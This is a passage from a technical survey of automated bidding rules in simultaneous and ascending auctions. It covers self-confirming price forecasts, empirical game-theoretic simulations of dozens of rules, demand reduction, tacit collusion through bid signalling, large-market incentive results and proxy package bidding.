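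Self-confirming forecasts do not always exist, however. In the earlier market, agent 1 values either item at 20 and agent 2 values only the pair, at 30. Suppose agent 1 always wins the opening tie. If agent 2 forecasts low prices, it bids, and both prices reach 15. If it forecasts 15 for each item, it expects no surplus from the pair and stays out. Agent 1 then buys one item for 1 and nobody bids on the other, so the closing prices are 1 and 0. If agent 2 forecasts those prices, it bids again, and both prices return to 15.

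Wellman and colleagues prove the general point by way of competitive equilibrium. If values are fixed and nothing is random, the auction can end in only one way, so a correct forecast has to give the exact closing prices. Agents that knew those prices would bid for the sets they most wanted and would get them. The prices would then be a competitive equilibrium, but this market has none. (The argument ignores differences of a single bid increment.)

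Uncertainty about values can allow price forecasts to settle even when no equilibrium prices exist. Wellman and colleagues studied four markets of the same kind, in which one agent wants a single item and the others need all of them, but drew the values at random. No draw had equilibrium prices, yet single-price forecasts settled within ten passes in three of the markets and fluctuated only slightly in the fourth.

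Distribution forecasts did less well in these markets. With two items, they never settled. With five items, they settled immediately on a price of 1 for the first item and zero for the others, because the agents that needed all five never bid. Such an agent would have to pay at least 1 for each of the other four items, and no simulated auction had produced a price that high for them. The program therefore treated every price up to 50 as equally likely, and the resulting average of about 25 per item was enough to keep these agents out. Wellman and colleagues point out that these agents were right not to bid, since the agent that wanted one item would have outbid them. Still, a designer should check whether a forecast is self-confirming only because no agent makes the bids that would test it.

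### Simulating the rules against each other

A rule can bid badly even with an accurate forecast, so the rules still need testing. There are far too many possible ways of bidding to compare a rule with all of them, so Wellman and colleagues used a method that researchers now call empirical game-theoretic analysis. In *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald (2024) say the earliest published example they know of is in the 2001 dissertation of William Walsh, who co-authored the supply-chain rules described earlier. The method has five steps.

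1. Specify the market, including the number of agents and items and the distribution of values.
2. Choose a list of bidding rules.
3. Choose a profile, which specifies how many agents use each rule. Simulate many auctions with that profile and record the average surplus of the agents using each rule.
4. Do the same for other profiles. The resulting table of payoffs is the empirical game.
5. Look for a profile in which no agent could raise its average surplus by switching to another rule on the list while the others kept theirs.

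A profile that passes step 5 is an equilibrium of the empirical game. This is weaker than a Bayes-Nash equilibrium of the actual auction, because the agents can use only the rules on the list and must choose one before they learn their own values.

In the simplest game that Wellman and colleagues describe, five agents choose between straightforward bidding and a single-price forecast based on simulated straightforward bidding. The agents are interchangeable before they learn their values, so there are six profiles, one for each number of forecasters from zero to five. If two agents are forecasting and a third is considering it, the third agent's current payoff is the average surplus of straightforward bidders in the profile with two forecasters, and its payoff after switching is the average surplus of forecasters in the profile with three. In the simulations, switching to the forecast raised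 an agent's average surplus however many others had already switched, and once all five were forecasting, none gained by switching back. The only equilibrium of this game is therefore for all five agents to forecast.

The 2024 survey by Wellman and colleagues gives a small numerical example. Three agents bid in three sealed-bid auctions held one after another, and winners pay their own bids. Each agent bids a fixed percentage of what the next item would add to the value of the items it has already won. The table shows the payoffs when each agent chooses between 30% and 50%.

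| Agents bidding 30% | Agents bidding 50% | Average surplus at 30% | Average surplus at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 51.5 | – |
| 2 | 1 | 44.7 | 44.2 |
| 1 | 2 | 36.9 | 40.9 |
| 0 | 3 | – | 36.8 |

All three agents bidding 30% is an equilibrium, because an agent that switched to 50% would reduce its surplus from 51.5 to 44.2. All three bidding 50% is not an equilibrium, because an agent that switched to 30% would raise its surplus from 36.8 to 36.9. Each figure is an average over 10,000 simulations, and the gain of 0.1 is so small that sampling error could have made this profile look like a second equilibrium.

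The survey gives a formula for how many simulations are enough. Suppose surpluses vary over a range of c and the table contains K payoffs. For all of them to be within a of their true values with probability 1 − δ, it is enough to simulate each profile

c² × ln(2K/δ) / (2a²)

times. The game with five agents and two rules has ten payoffs. If surpluses range over 100 units, getting every payoff to within 0.1 with 95% probability takes about 3 million auctions per profile. In an equilibrium of the estimated game, no agent could then gain more than 0.2 by switching in the game being simulated. Areyan Viqueria, Cousins and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Equilibria of Simulation-Based Games*, proved guarantees of this kind and found in tests that the estimates were accurate more often than the theory predicts. The formula is cautious, so fewer simulations will often do.

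### A test of 53 bidding rules

Wellman and colleagues used this method to compare 53 rules in the market with five agents and five time slots. The rules were straightforward bidding, 20 sunk-aware rules with different values of k, 13 rules that used single-price forecasts and 19 that used distribution forecasts. They expected the rule that used the self-confirming distribution forecast to do well.

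With 53 rules and five agents, there are about 4.2 million profiles. Wellman and colleagues simulated 4,457 of them, roughly one in a thousand, running an average of 7 million auctions per profile. This was enough to test their favoured rule, because checking whether it is an equilibrium for all five agents to use the same rule takes only 53 profiles. In one, all five agents use the rule, and in each of the other 52, one agent switches to a different alternative.

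When all five agents used the self-confirming distribution forecast, their average surplus was 4.51, and no agent could gain by switching to any other rule on the list.

Wellman and colleagues found several reasons to doubt that there are other equilibria among the millions of profiles they did not simulate, though they could not rule them out. In every other profile they simulated, some agent could gain at least 0.13 by switching rules. They also considered agents that choose between two rules at random. They had simulated every combination of the two rules for 49 of the 1,326 pairs that exclude the favoured rule. For each of these pairs, whatever the probabilities of choosing each rule, an agent could gain at least 0.32 by switching to something else, about 7% of the average surplus when everyone uses the self-confirming forecast.

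The next most stable profile had four agents using the self-confirming forecast and one using a distribution forecast from simulated straightforward bidding. This simpler forecast was also among the three best alternatives in most of the other markets where the comparison was made. It needs only one batch of simulations, so it is a sensible first version for a designer who has not yet set up the repeated procedure.

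### Other markets, and one clear failure

Wellman and colleagues then ran less thorough tests on 16 more scheduling markets, with three to eight agents and three to seven slots. In half of the markets, all job lengths were equally likely, while in the rest, half the jobs needed one slot, a quarter needed two, and so on. In eleven markets, they first tried 26 alternatives to the self-confirming forecast and then simulated every combination of seven promising rules. In the other five, they only simulated combinations of seven rules.

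When all agents used the self-confirming forecast, the most that one agent could gain by switching was below 0.1 in 14 of the 16 markets, and zero in six of those. The table gives some of the results. Its last column shows how often agents choose the self-confirming forecast in equilibria where every agent picks its rule at random, with the same probabilities as the others. Wellman and colleagues searched for these equilibria only in markets with up to six agents.

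| Time slots | Agents | Job lengths | Largest gain from switching | Use of the self-confirming forecast in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | mostly short | 0 | 99.8% |
| 7 | 6 | mostly short | 0.003 | 54.9% |
| 3 | 5 | all equally likely | 0 | 100% |
| 3 | 3 | all equally likely | 0.097 | 72.5% |
| 5 | 3 | all equally likely | 0.103 | 80.9% |
| 7 | 8 | all equally likely | 0.133 | – |

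The gain was about 5% of the average surplus in the market with seven slots and eight agents, and below 2% everywhere else. The rule came closest to equilibrium when most jobs were short, perhaps because agents that need only one or two slots run less risk of ending up with part of a bundle.

The rule failed in the two-item market with fixed values, where no self-confirming forecast exists. The search cycled between a few forecasts until it reached its limit of 100 passes, and the program returned the average of the last ten. Agents that used this average to bid usually lost money, whatever rules the others used. They would have done better by never bidding, which was another rule on the list.

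Averaging forecasts can lead to losses, as the earlier cycle with single forecast prices shows. The forecasts alternated between (15, 15), which keeps agent 2 out, and (1, 0), which brings it in. Their average is (8, 7.5), a total of 15.5 for a pair worth 30, so agent 2 bids and loses 15. A program that cannot find a self-confirming forecast should therefore report the failure to its owner rather than silently bid on an average.

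### How far the results carry over

The 53-rule study shows only that an agent could not gain by switching to one of the other 52 rules. Wellman and colleagues believed that their list included the best candidates known at the time, but they left out rules that learn from earlier bidding. Pacaud and colleagues later simulated auctions with budgets and an activity rule, and found that bidders using self-confirming distributions gained by switching to tree search. The best rule also depends on the kind of valuation. When Wellman and colleagues tested 51 rules in a market for substitutes, simple demand reduction beat forecasting. Anyone with a new rule can add it to the list and simulate it against the best existing rules.

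The results also depend on the assumed distribution of values. A designer who thinks most jobs are short when most are long will produce a forecast that is self-confirming in the simulation but too low in the real market. Forecasts that are too low are the dangerous ones, because they lead the agent to enter auctions it should avoid. Even with the right distribution of values, the forecast is correct only if the other bidders use the same rule. If the designer knows that they bid straightforwardly, it makes more sense to simulate straightforward bidding. In either case, the agent should log both forecast and actual closing prices, so that the owner can replace a forecast that is repeatedly wrong.

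### Forecasts in sealed-bid auctions

Forecasting has a firmer theoretical basis when bidders cannot respond to each other. In *Self-Confirming Price Prediction Strategies for Simultaneous One-Shot Auctions*, Wellman, Sodomka and Greenwald (2012) studied simultaneous auctions in which each agent submits one sealed bid per item (in their simulations, the highest bidder paid the second-highest bid). Rivals affect an agent in such auctions only through their highest bid on each item. If the agents' values are independent, a set of strategies is a Bayes-Nash equilibrium exactly when each agent bids as well as possible given a correct forecast of those highest rival bids. This result does not carry over to ascending auctions, where a bid can change what rivals do next.

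To use this result, an agent must find good bids for a given forecast. The best method in the study starts with a rough set of bids and improves them one at a time. For each item, the agent works out how much winning it would add on average, given its chances of winning the others, and bids that amount. Suppose it values a pair of items at 30 and a single item at nothing, and the highest rival bid on each item is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 20. If it starts by bidding 10 on item 2, it wins that item half the time, so item 1 is worth 15 to it on average. A bid of 15 on item 1 wins three times in four, so the agent raises its bid on item 2 to 22.5. That bid is certain to win, so the agent raises its bid on item 1 to 30, and then its bid on item 2 to 30. It wins both items and pays about 20 on average, for a surplus of 10.

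The starting point matters, because an agent that started with bids of zero on both items would never raise either one. In one of the test markets, though, the method achieved 98.8% of the highest possible expected profit.

Wellman and colleagues proved that nearly correct forecasts lead to an approximate equilibrium, but their bound on what an agent could gain by departing from it can be loose. The bound is the sum of two terms. The first is twice the largest error in the chance of winning any group of bundles, multiplied by the highest possible value. The second is four times the largest error in the forecast distribution, multiplied by the highest possible total bid. If both errors are 0.01, the highest value is 50 and the highest total bid is 100, an agent might still gain as much as 5. The researchers therefore also tested the approach in simulation, using 44 rules across five markets.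 In four of the markets, agents in equilibrium mostly used versions of the one-at-a-time method with self-confirming forecasts, and in the fifth the method did almost as well as the equilibrium rules. These results covered both complements and substitutes, whereas in the ascending auctions the best rules for either kind of good had done badly with the other.

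## Checking whether an agent gains by departing from the rule

The guarantees for straightforward bidding assume that every agent follows the rule. If an agent could earn more by bidding differently, its owner has a reason to reprogram it. A designer can measure the possible gain by letting one agent try alternatives while all the others follow the rule, then comparing its surplus with what it would earn by following the rule too. The agent gains almost nothing in a few kinds of market, but in many others it does better by bidding on fewer items than the rule prescribes.

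### Markets where the rule serves the agent

When one item is for sale, the agent's best plan is to keep bidding until the price reaches what the item is worth to it. If it stops earlier, it may miss a profitable purchase, and if it continues, it may overpay. Changing its stopping point doesn't change what it pays when it wins, because its last rival's limit sets the price. Wellman and colleagues point out that the auction is then equivalent to a sealed-bid auction at the second-highest price, provided that nobody can bid above the ask price.

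When values are additive and rivals bid straightforwardly, the auctions are independent, so the same reasoning applies to each. Brown University's notes give 2kε as the most an agent could gain by departing from the rule across k auctions with bid increment ε, or $20 for ten auctions with a $1 increment.

Straightforward bidding is still not dominant with additive values, because a rival can threaten to bid on one item if the agent bids on another. Suppose the agent values A at 20 and B at 6, and the rival values them at 15 and 10. If both bid straightforwardly, the agent gets A for about 15 and the rival gets B for about 6. Suppose instead that the rival bids on A only if the agent bids on B. The agent then does better to ignore B and take A for almost nothing.

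The third case is a market for identical items in which each buyer wants only one. Under the rule, a buyer bids wherever the price is lowest. Suppose five buyers, with values of 10, 9, 8, 6 and 4, compete for three items. The first three buyers win at about 6, the price at which the fourth drops out. The buyer with a value of 9 can't lower that price, because it has no second purchase to forgo. Peters and Severinov (2001), in *Internet Auctions with Many Traders*, found an equilibrium of this kind for a market like eBay, where each seller runs its own auction and sets its own reserve price. Its bidding rules are very simple and don't depend on what buyers believe about each other or on how many traders there are.

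In all three cases, a winner pays roughly what its presence costs the other bidders, an amount known as its Vickrey payment. This amount depends only on the others' values, so the agent cannot reduce it by pretending to have different values. Lavi and Oren, in *Side-Communication Yields Efficiency of Ascending Auctions*, note that the lowest competitive equilibrium prices equal the Vickrey payments if all agents have additive values or if all have single-unit demand.

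For example, in the earlier run with three buyers, each wanting one of two different goods, the best assignment without B would have given good 1 to A and good 2 to C, for a total value of 15. With B present, A gets good 2, which A values at 7, and C gets nothing. B's presence therefore reduces their combined value by 8, which equals the lowest equilibrium price of good 1.

The two amounts can differ for other substitutes. In Lavi and Oren's example, two agents compete for items a and b.

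| | a alone | b alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 10 | 4 | 12 |
| Agent 2 | 10 | 5 | 14 |

If both bid straightforwardly and the increments are tiny, agent 1 wins a at 9 and agent 2 wins b at 3. Agent 1 gets 10 instead of 12 because of agent 2's presence, a loss of only 2, so agent 2 pays 1 too much. Agent 2's own bids cause this overpayment. Once a reaches 8 and b reaches 2, agent 1 is indifferent between them, and each time agent 2 raises the price of a, agent 1 goes back to bidding on b. If agent 2 stopped bidding on a at that point, it would win b for 2.

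However, agent 2 cannot tell from the prices that it should stop, because it would win both items if it kept bidding against a weaker rival. Lavi and Oren prove that bidding alone cannot fully solve this problem. Even with two agents and two substitute items, no ex post equilibrium always produces the best allocation unless the agents can communicate outside the bidding.

### Asking for fewer items than the agent wants

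An agent has a stronger incentive to depart from the rule when it wants several units of the same item. Suppose two identical items are for sale. Bidder 1 values the first it gets at 10 and a second at 9. Bidder 2 wants only one and values it at 8. If both bid straightforwardly, prices rise until bidder 2 drops out, and bidder 1 pays about 8 for each item, for a surplus of 19 − 16 = 3. If bidder 1 instead bids for only one item from the start, bidder 2 takes the other, both prices stay near zero, and bidder 1's surplus is about 10.

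The total value falls only from 19 to 18, because bidder 2 values its item almost as much as bidder 1 would have, but the seller's receipts fall from about 16 to almost nothing. Demand reduction can therefore be a serious problem for a seller even when it barely lowers the total value.

Bidder 1 needs some idea of bidder 2's value to know whether to hold back. If bidder 2's value is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10, straightforward bidding earns bidder 1 an average of 9.1, while holding back and asking for only one item earns 10. If the range is only 0 to 6, straightforward bidding earns an average of 13, which is more than bidder 1 would earn by holding back.

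The loss in total value can be much larger in theory. In *On the Inefficiency of the Uniform Price Auction*, Markakis and Telelis (2012) studied sealed-bid auctions in which all winners pay the same price per unit and each further unit is worth no more to a bidder than the one before. They showed that when bidders know each other's values and avoid bids that are never better than some alternative, an equilibrium in fixed bids keeps at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the highest possible total value. When bidders don't know each other's values, the guarantee is about a quarter of that maximum. These are worst cases, and simulated losses have been far smaller.

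### How much to hold back

Wellman and colleagues propose a simple demand-reduction rule for identical items. The agent ranks the items from cheapest to dearest and adds a charge of κ to the perceived price of the second, 2κ to that of the third, and so on. For the item in position l, the perceived price is

ρ = p + κ(l − 1) if the agent is winning the item,

ρ = p + ε + κ(l − 1) if it is not.

The charge represents how a further purchase affects the price of everything else the agent buys. The rest of the program stays the same, and setting κ = 0 gives straightforward bidding. The table applies the rule to bidder 1 in the example above, ignoring the increment.

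| κ | Price at which bidder 1 gives up the second item | Surplus if the rival's value is 3 | Surplus if the rival's value is 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 13 | 3 |
| 2 | 7 | 13 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 | 13 | 6 |
| 9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

With a moderate κ, the agent can win both items against a weak rival and limit what it pays against a strong one. Reducing demand late achieves little because the price has already risen. With κ = 2, bidder 1 gives up the second item only when the price reaches 7, and gains no more than by bidding straightforwardly.

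To find out how much demand reduction benefits an agent, Wellman and colleagues simulated an empirical game with five agents and five identical items. Each agent's value for its first item was a random number up to 127, and its value for each further item was a random number up to its value for the previous one. The 51 rules were straightforward bidding, 47 demand-reduction rules with κ from 1 to 120, one sunk-aware rule and two forecasting rules.

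One forecasting rule, designed for this problem, predicts how the closing price depends on the number of items the agent tries to win. The forecast comes from simulations in which one agent ignores its own values and tries to win exactly one item, then exactly two, and so on, while the others bid using the current forecast. The program repeats the simulations until the forecast stops changing, which it did within 30 passes.

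The researchers simulated 16,542 of the 3.48 million possible profiles. In 96% of them, the most profitable switch they found was to a demand-reduction rule with κ between 10 and 22. In the most stable profiles, every agent used a κ between 14 and 17. These values of κ equal roughly 33–40% of the average closing price under straightforward bidding, so an agent at such an equilibrium holds back noticeably but still competes for several items.

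| Rule used by all five agents | Average surplus | Efficiency | Most an agent could gain by switching alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straightforward bidding | 34.27 | 100% | 1.45 |
| κ = 14 | 44.67 | 98.82% | 0.020 |
| κ = 16 | 45.77 | 98.55% | 0.001 |
| κ = 18 | 46.81 | 98.26% | 0.035 |
| Forecast of own price effect | 52.06 | 93.75% | 2.86 |

When everyone else bids straightforwardly, an agent that switches to demand reduction gains about 4%. Even this small incentive can lead to a large change in prices. If all five agents switch to κ = 16, each earns about a third more at the seller's expense, and less than 1.5% of the total value is lost.

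The forecasting agents earned the most as a group because they all reduced demand heavily. But each could do better by competing harder while the others held back, so this arrangement is unstable. Wellman and colleagues suspect that the forecast exaggerates the agent's effect on prices. The forecast assumes that the agent will stick to its chosen number of items, but the agent reconsiders in every round.

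The setting κ = 16 suits this number of agents and these values, so a designer should not copy it to another market. There, the designer can simulate straightforward bidding first, try charges of about a third of the average closing price, and then adjust them.

### The best reply to straightforward bidders

*Optimal strategy against straightforward bidding in clock auctions* (Zeroual et al.) computes the best possible reply to straightforward bidders instead of trying a list of rules. It uses a model of the French 5G auction of 2020, in which bidders competed for eleven identical blocks of spectrum. In this clock auction, a single price rises until total demand is no more than eleven blocks, and no bidder may increase its request as the price rises.

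The calculation is manageable for two reasons. A group of straightforward bidders behaves exactly like one large straightforward bidder, so the agent only has to track the group's total demand. And in the value models studied, the chance of each possible demand in the next round depends only on the current demand and the prices. The program can therefore start from the last possible round and work backwards, finding the best request in every situation.

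Suppose the price is 70 and the increment is 3. The rivals want nine blocks and the agent wants three, which is one more in total than is available. The rivals' values for individual blocks are random numbers between 0 and 110, so each of the nine blocks they still want has a 37/40 chance of being worth more than 73 to them. The agent values its first three blocks at 100, 90 and 77.

At 73, a straightforward bidder would still ask for three blocks. The auction would then have about a 50% chance of ending at that price, for a surplus of 267 − 219 = 48. Otherwise the price would go to 76, where the agent's best choice is to take two blocks for a surplus of 38. The expected surplus is about 43. If the agent asks for only two blocks at 73, the auction is sure to end there, with a surplus of 190 − 146 = 44. The best reply is therefore to give up the third block, even though it is worth more than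 its price.

The researchers proved that a bidder using the best reply never asks for more than a straightforward bidder would. They then compared both strategies with a bidder that knows its rivals' values in advance. This bidder can work out the price at which the rivals would leave it one block, two blocks and so on, and pick the most profitable number. The researchers simulated 10,000 auctions for each of six ranges of rivals' values. When values were uniformly distributed, straightforward bidding earned about 88% of what the perfectly informed bidder earned, and the best reply earned 94–95%. In more than half of these auctions, the best reply earned exactly as much as the perfectly informed bidder.

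The best reply raised the agent's surplus by about 7%. To get this gain, the agent needs a probability distribution for its rivals' values, which telecom companies keep secret. If the assumed distribution is wrong, some or all of the gain may disappear.

The best reply to straightforward bidding offers some protection against rivals who bid in other ways. If high demand in one round makes high demand in the next more likely, the agent's expected surplus is no lower when rivals ask for fewer blocks than straightforward bidders would. Such rivals include those who also use the best reply. But the guarantee does not cover rivals who ask for more, for instance to punish the agent. The researchers also do not determine whether it is an equilibrium for everyone to use this strategy.

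### When a constant request is best

Zeroual and colleagues studied small increments using a clock-auction model with several categories of items, in which the agent knows all of its rivals' values. If the rivals bid straightforwardly and regard the items as substitutes, the agent can do no better than choose one bundle at the start and ask for it in every round.

Suppose a more complicated plan ends with the agent winning some bundle. Its bids for other bundles along the way may have raised prices but can't have lowered them. Because the rivals regard the items as substitutes, a higher price in one category can't make the rest of the bundle cheaper. Bidding for the final bundle throughout would therefore have cost the same or less.

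An agent can gain by first bidding on an item it doesn't want when the items are complements for a rival. Suppose a rival values A alone at 1, B alone at 2 and the pair at 5, and the agent wants only A. Prices start at 2.90 for A and 1.80 for B, with increments of 0.20 and 0.40. At these prices the rival wants both. If the agent bids on A, its price rises to 3.10, the rival drops A, and the agent pays 3.10. If the agent first bids on B, the price of B rises to 2.20, and the rival no longer wants either item. The agent can then switch to A and buy it for 2.90.

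The result for substitutes lets designers test how much an agent could gain by departing from the rule. They can replay each simulated auction once for every bundle, with the agent asking for that bundle throughout, and record the highest surplus. No strategy could have earned more, even with perfect information, so the agent could gain at most the difference between this figure and its surplus from straightforward bidding. In the French model, that difference is about 12%. Eleven identical blocks require only twelve replays, including one in which the agent asks for nothing, but the number grows quickly with more categories. The theorem applies to clock auctions, and extending it to auctions with separate bids on each item is left to future work.

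A simplified version of a 2017 Australian spectrum auction illustrates the result. It has two bidders, TPG and Vodafone, and two lots in each of two bands. In the real auction, TPG won the two lots in the 1800 MHz band and Vodafone won the two in the 2 GHz band. Average prices per lot rose from A$765,000 to A$1.165 million in the 1800 MHz band and from A$905,500 to A$3.501 million in the 2 GHz band. If each company had asked only for the lots it eventually won, the simplified auction would have ended at the opening prices.

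The companies' real values are unknown, so the analysis uses random values consistent with the outcome. In the example shown, TPG could have nearly doubled its surplus by asking for a single 2 GHz lot if Vodafone bid straightforwardly. If TPG bid straightforwardly, Vodafone would have done best to ask for both 1800 MHz lots, for a surplus of about A$4.5 million instead of A$3.9 million. If both had departed from the rule in these ways, the auction would have ended at once with one 2 GHz lot unsold, and TPG would have regretted not asking for that lot too. A best reply to straightforward bidding can therefore be a poor choice when the rival also bids strategically.

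### Signals and tacit collusion

Demand reduction is even more profitable if rivals reduce their demand too, and bidders can try to arrange this through their bids. *Collusion via Signaling in Multiple Object Auctions with Complementarities* (Kwasnica and Sherstyuk, 2001) describes how some bidders in American spectrum auctions used the last three digits of their bids as messages. A bid of several million dollars could end in the number of another licence, to warn a rival of retaliation on that licence. In 1997 the FCC fined Mercury PCS $650,000 for this.

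Bidders can also signal by choosing where to bid first. Brusco and Lopomo worked out an equilibrium for two bidders and two items with additive values. Each bidder starts with its favourite item. If they choose different items, both stop. If they choose the same one, they compete until one prefers to switch to the other item, and then both stop. Neither departs from this because the other would then go back to bidding up to its full value on both items.

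In one of Kwasnica and Sherstyuk's examples, bidder 1 values A at 38 and B at 8, and bidder 2 values them at 36 and 29. Under straightforward bidding, bidder 1 gets A for 36 and bidder 2 gets B for 8, with surpluses of 2 and 21. Under the collusive plan, they compete for A until its price reaches 8. Bidder 2 then switches to B and gets it for 1, which raises the surpluses to 30 and 28. In effect, each bids straightforwardly while pretending to want at most one item.

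The plan can also reduce the total value of the allocation and leave one of the colluders worse off. If bidder 1 values the items at 96 and 72 and bidder 2 values them at 6 and 54, bidder 1 takes the first item and bidder 2 the second, each at a price of 1. The total value is 150, compared with 168 if bidder 1 won both. Bidder 1's surplus is 95, although it would have earned 108 by competing. The plan is still worth joining because bidders must decide without knowing each other's values, and joining gives them a higher surplus on average.

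Kwasnica and Sherstyuk tested whether people find such arrangements without talking to each other. Groups of two or five students stayed together for up to 25 auctions, each for two items. The researchers classed a market as competitive if prices were on average no more than 15% below the level that straightforward bidding predicts. With two inexperienced bidders and additive values, 9 of 30 markets were not competitive. Most pairs who had taken part before also kept prices low. In these low-price markets, 77% of participants usually bid first, or highest, on the item they valued more.

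None of the markets with five bidders was collusive. With additive values, their average prices were within 2% of the competitive prediction, and efficiency was about 98%. Collusion was also rare between two bidders when winning both items brought a large bonus, since splitting the items meant giving up the bonus. Collusion is probably less likely in one-off auctions than in the experiment, where participants could build trust, or punish each other, over many rounds.

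A memoryless agent can't carry out threats that depend on earlier bids, so it is poorly suited to this kind of scheme. That may be an advantage for an owner who wants to avoid trouble with regulators. A learning agent needs closer supervision because it may learn to retaliate on its own.

Communication does not always reduce total value. In Lavi and Oren's example, a one-bit message, sent when agent 1 becomes indifferent between the items, is enough to fix the overpayment. Agent 1 then stops bidding on b, the agents compete only for a, and the final prices are 9 and 2, the Vickrey payments. The allocation is unchanged, and neither agent regrets its bids. Bidders could easily misuse a private channel, so an auctioneer would do better to build the exchange into the auction's rules, as Lavi and Oren also suggest.

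### Whether strategy stops mattering in large markets

Walsh and Wellman defended their supply-chain rule partly by arguing that one agent among many has little influence on prices. Economists have proved versions of this claim, but only under conditions that a particular market may not meet.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Empirical Revenue Maximization Algorithm with Endogenous Sampling* (2020) summarises a theorem by the economists Azevedo and Budish about sealed-bid auctions that sell identical units at a uniform price. If each bidder wants one unit and bidders draw their values independently from the same distribution, honest bidding is an approximate Bayes-Nash equilibrium, and the most a bidder can expect to gain by departing from it shrinks to zero as the number of bidders grows. For one family of pricing rules and values within a fixed range, the paper adds an upper bound on this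 gain that is roughly proportional to the inverse cube root of the number of bidders, so halving the bound takes more than eight times as many bidders.

The claim is about expected gains, and in a particular case an agent can gain as much by departing from the rule against 999 rivals as against one. For example, there may be 1,000 identical items and 999 rivals who each want one and value it at exactly 8. Bidder 1 again values its first item at 10 and its second at 9. Total demand is 1,001, so straightforward bidding drives the price to about 8, and bidder 1 gains 3. If bidder 1 asks for only one item, demand falls to 1,000, the price stays near zero, and bidder 1 gains 10.

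This happens because demand barely exceeds supply and all the rivals would quit at the same price. Suppose instead that 2,000 rivals have values spread evenly between 0 and 10. The price is then about 5, and one unit less demand lowers it by about 0.005. Bidder 1 would give up a gain of 4 on its second item to save about 0.005 on the first. Having many rivals reduces the benefit of cutting demand because another buyer is always willing to pay almost the same price.

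Theorists distinguish between guarantees that hold on average and those that hold in every case. According to *Efficiency, Envy, and Incentives in Combinatorial Assignment* (2025), uniform-price auctions satisfy a large-market condition that averages over what other bidders might report, but fail a stricter one that requires honesty to be nearly optimal whatever the others report. Under both conditions, every agent may still be able to gain slightly by lying. Both rely on the assumption that agents will not bother to do so, which is less safe for software that can easily search for small gains.

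Another question is whether the allocation is good even if everyone bids strategically. *The Price of Anarchy in Large Games* (2015) covers several goods sold in simultaneous sealed-bid uniform-price auctions, one per good. If every bidder has some fixed chance of not turning up, all equilibria approach full efficiency as the market grows, and the loss shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of bidders. The random absences make it hard for any bidder to know, as bidder 1 did, that demand is just above supply. Uncertainty about supply alone is not enough, and the paper gives an example in which some inefficiency remains no matter how large the market becomes. *Large Market Games with Near Optimal Efficiency* (2015) describes earlier results that required every agent to be small and to bid honestly with some positive probability.

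These uniform-price theorems apply to sealed bids, so they do not rule out the threats and signals that an ascending auction makes possible. The relevant size is also the number of bidders competing for each item, which can be small even in a large market. For example, a supply chain with 500 firms may have only two suppliers of a particular part. The simulations and experiments suggest that collusion and demand reduction disappear at different numbers of bidders. Five bidders were enough to prevent collusion among the students, but agents in the 51-rule study still gained by reducing demand when there were five of them.

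Some system designers assume the large-market result instead of showing that it applies. In *Bring Your Own Objective*, Narang, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) propose DMart, a system in which applications in a datacentre bid for network capacity. Each link runs a new sealed-bid auction in the time a signal takes to reach its destination and return, and winners pay the highest losing bid. Narang and colleagues prove that honest bidding is best if an application's bid doesn't affect later prices. An honest bid here is how much winning now would improve the application's prospects, net of expected future payments.

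Narang and colleagues acknowledge that real datacentres do not always meet this condition. An application that is in no hurry might bid high early to delay rivals with deadlines, hoping that they will miss them and leave, and that prices will then fall. To discourage this, DMart shows bidding programs only an overall distribution of prices and charges for each data transfer after it finishes. These measures make it harder for a program to learn how its bids affect prices, but its bids still affect them. Narang and colleagues also assume that bidders cooperate, and do not claim a full defence against coalitions.

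A designer who wants to treat bidders as price-takers can test that assumption by removing one unit of one agent's demand in each simulated auction, rerunning the bidding, and recording how far prices fall. The agent's saving is the fall in price multiplied by the number of units it still buys. The agent gains from reducing its demand if this saving exceeds the surplus it loses on the missing unit. The test should include the largest buyers and the auctions where demand only just exceeds supply, because an average over all agents can hide the few that have a strong reason to reduce their demand.

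## Changing the auction so that the simple rule is in the agent's interest

In the earlier example of demand reduction, bidder 1 gained 3 by bidding straightforwardly for two identical items and 10 by asking for only one. A designer who controls the auction as well as the agents can remove the incentive to ask for less by letting bidders name a price for the pair. Bidder 2, who wants a single item, never offers more than 8, so bidder 1 can win both items, worth 19 to it, with one offer just above 8. Its surplus is then about 11, so it no longer gains by asking for only one.

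### Bidding on packages through a proxy

Ausubel and Milgrom (2001), in *Ascending Auctions with Package Bidding*, analyse an auction in which a bidder may bid on any set of items, called a package, but can win with at most one of its bids. After each round, the auctioneer finds the combination of compatible bids with the highest total and makes those bidders the provisional winners. Losing bids stay in force because they may win later in combination with another bidder's new bid. When bidding stops, the winners pay what they bid.

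A straightforward bidder in this auction compares packages instead of items. It works out its surplus for each package at the lowest price it could now bid. It then bids on the package with the highest surplus, or on several if they tie. A bid on a pair wins both items or neither, so the exposure problem disappears. The traveller's agent can offer up to $300 for the two flights without the risk of buying just one.

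The auctioneer can also supply a proxy agent, a program that bids straightforwardly using values its owner reports. The owner doesn't have to report everything at the start. *Preventing Strategic Manipulation in Iterative Auctions* (Parkes and Ungar, 2000) gives a single-item example in which the owner gives the proxy a range, say $50 to $80. The proxy bids while the price is below $50 and would quit above $80. In between, it prompts the owner for a narrower range within the old one. Parkes and Ungar reject proxies that need complete values in advance, since such proxies would turn the auction into a sealed-bid one.

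Reporting values gradually can save a lot of work. In an example from Ausubel and Milgrom, one buyer badly wants a particular pair out of three goods, but nobody else knows which pair. Two other buyers must pay for research to learn what each good is worth to them. A sealed-bid auction needs all six of these valuations to guarantee the best allocation. In the ascending auction, the first buyer's opening bid reveals the pair, so the other two buyers need to value only the third good, for a total of two valuations.

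If every proxy bids straightforwardly, no group of buyers could join with the seller and trade among themselves in a way that made all of them better off. Economists say that such an outcome is in the core. To see why it holds here, think of each proxy as holding out for a certain profit π. It offers v − π for every package worth more than π to its owner, and it lowers π a little whenever it is losing. Let w(S) be the highest total value that a group S of buyers could get from the items. Together, these buyers are offering the seller at least w(S) minus the profits they are holding out for. The auctioneer takes the best offer from any group, so the seller's revenue R satisfies

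R + Σ π(i) ≥ w(S) for every group S,

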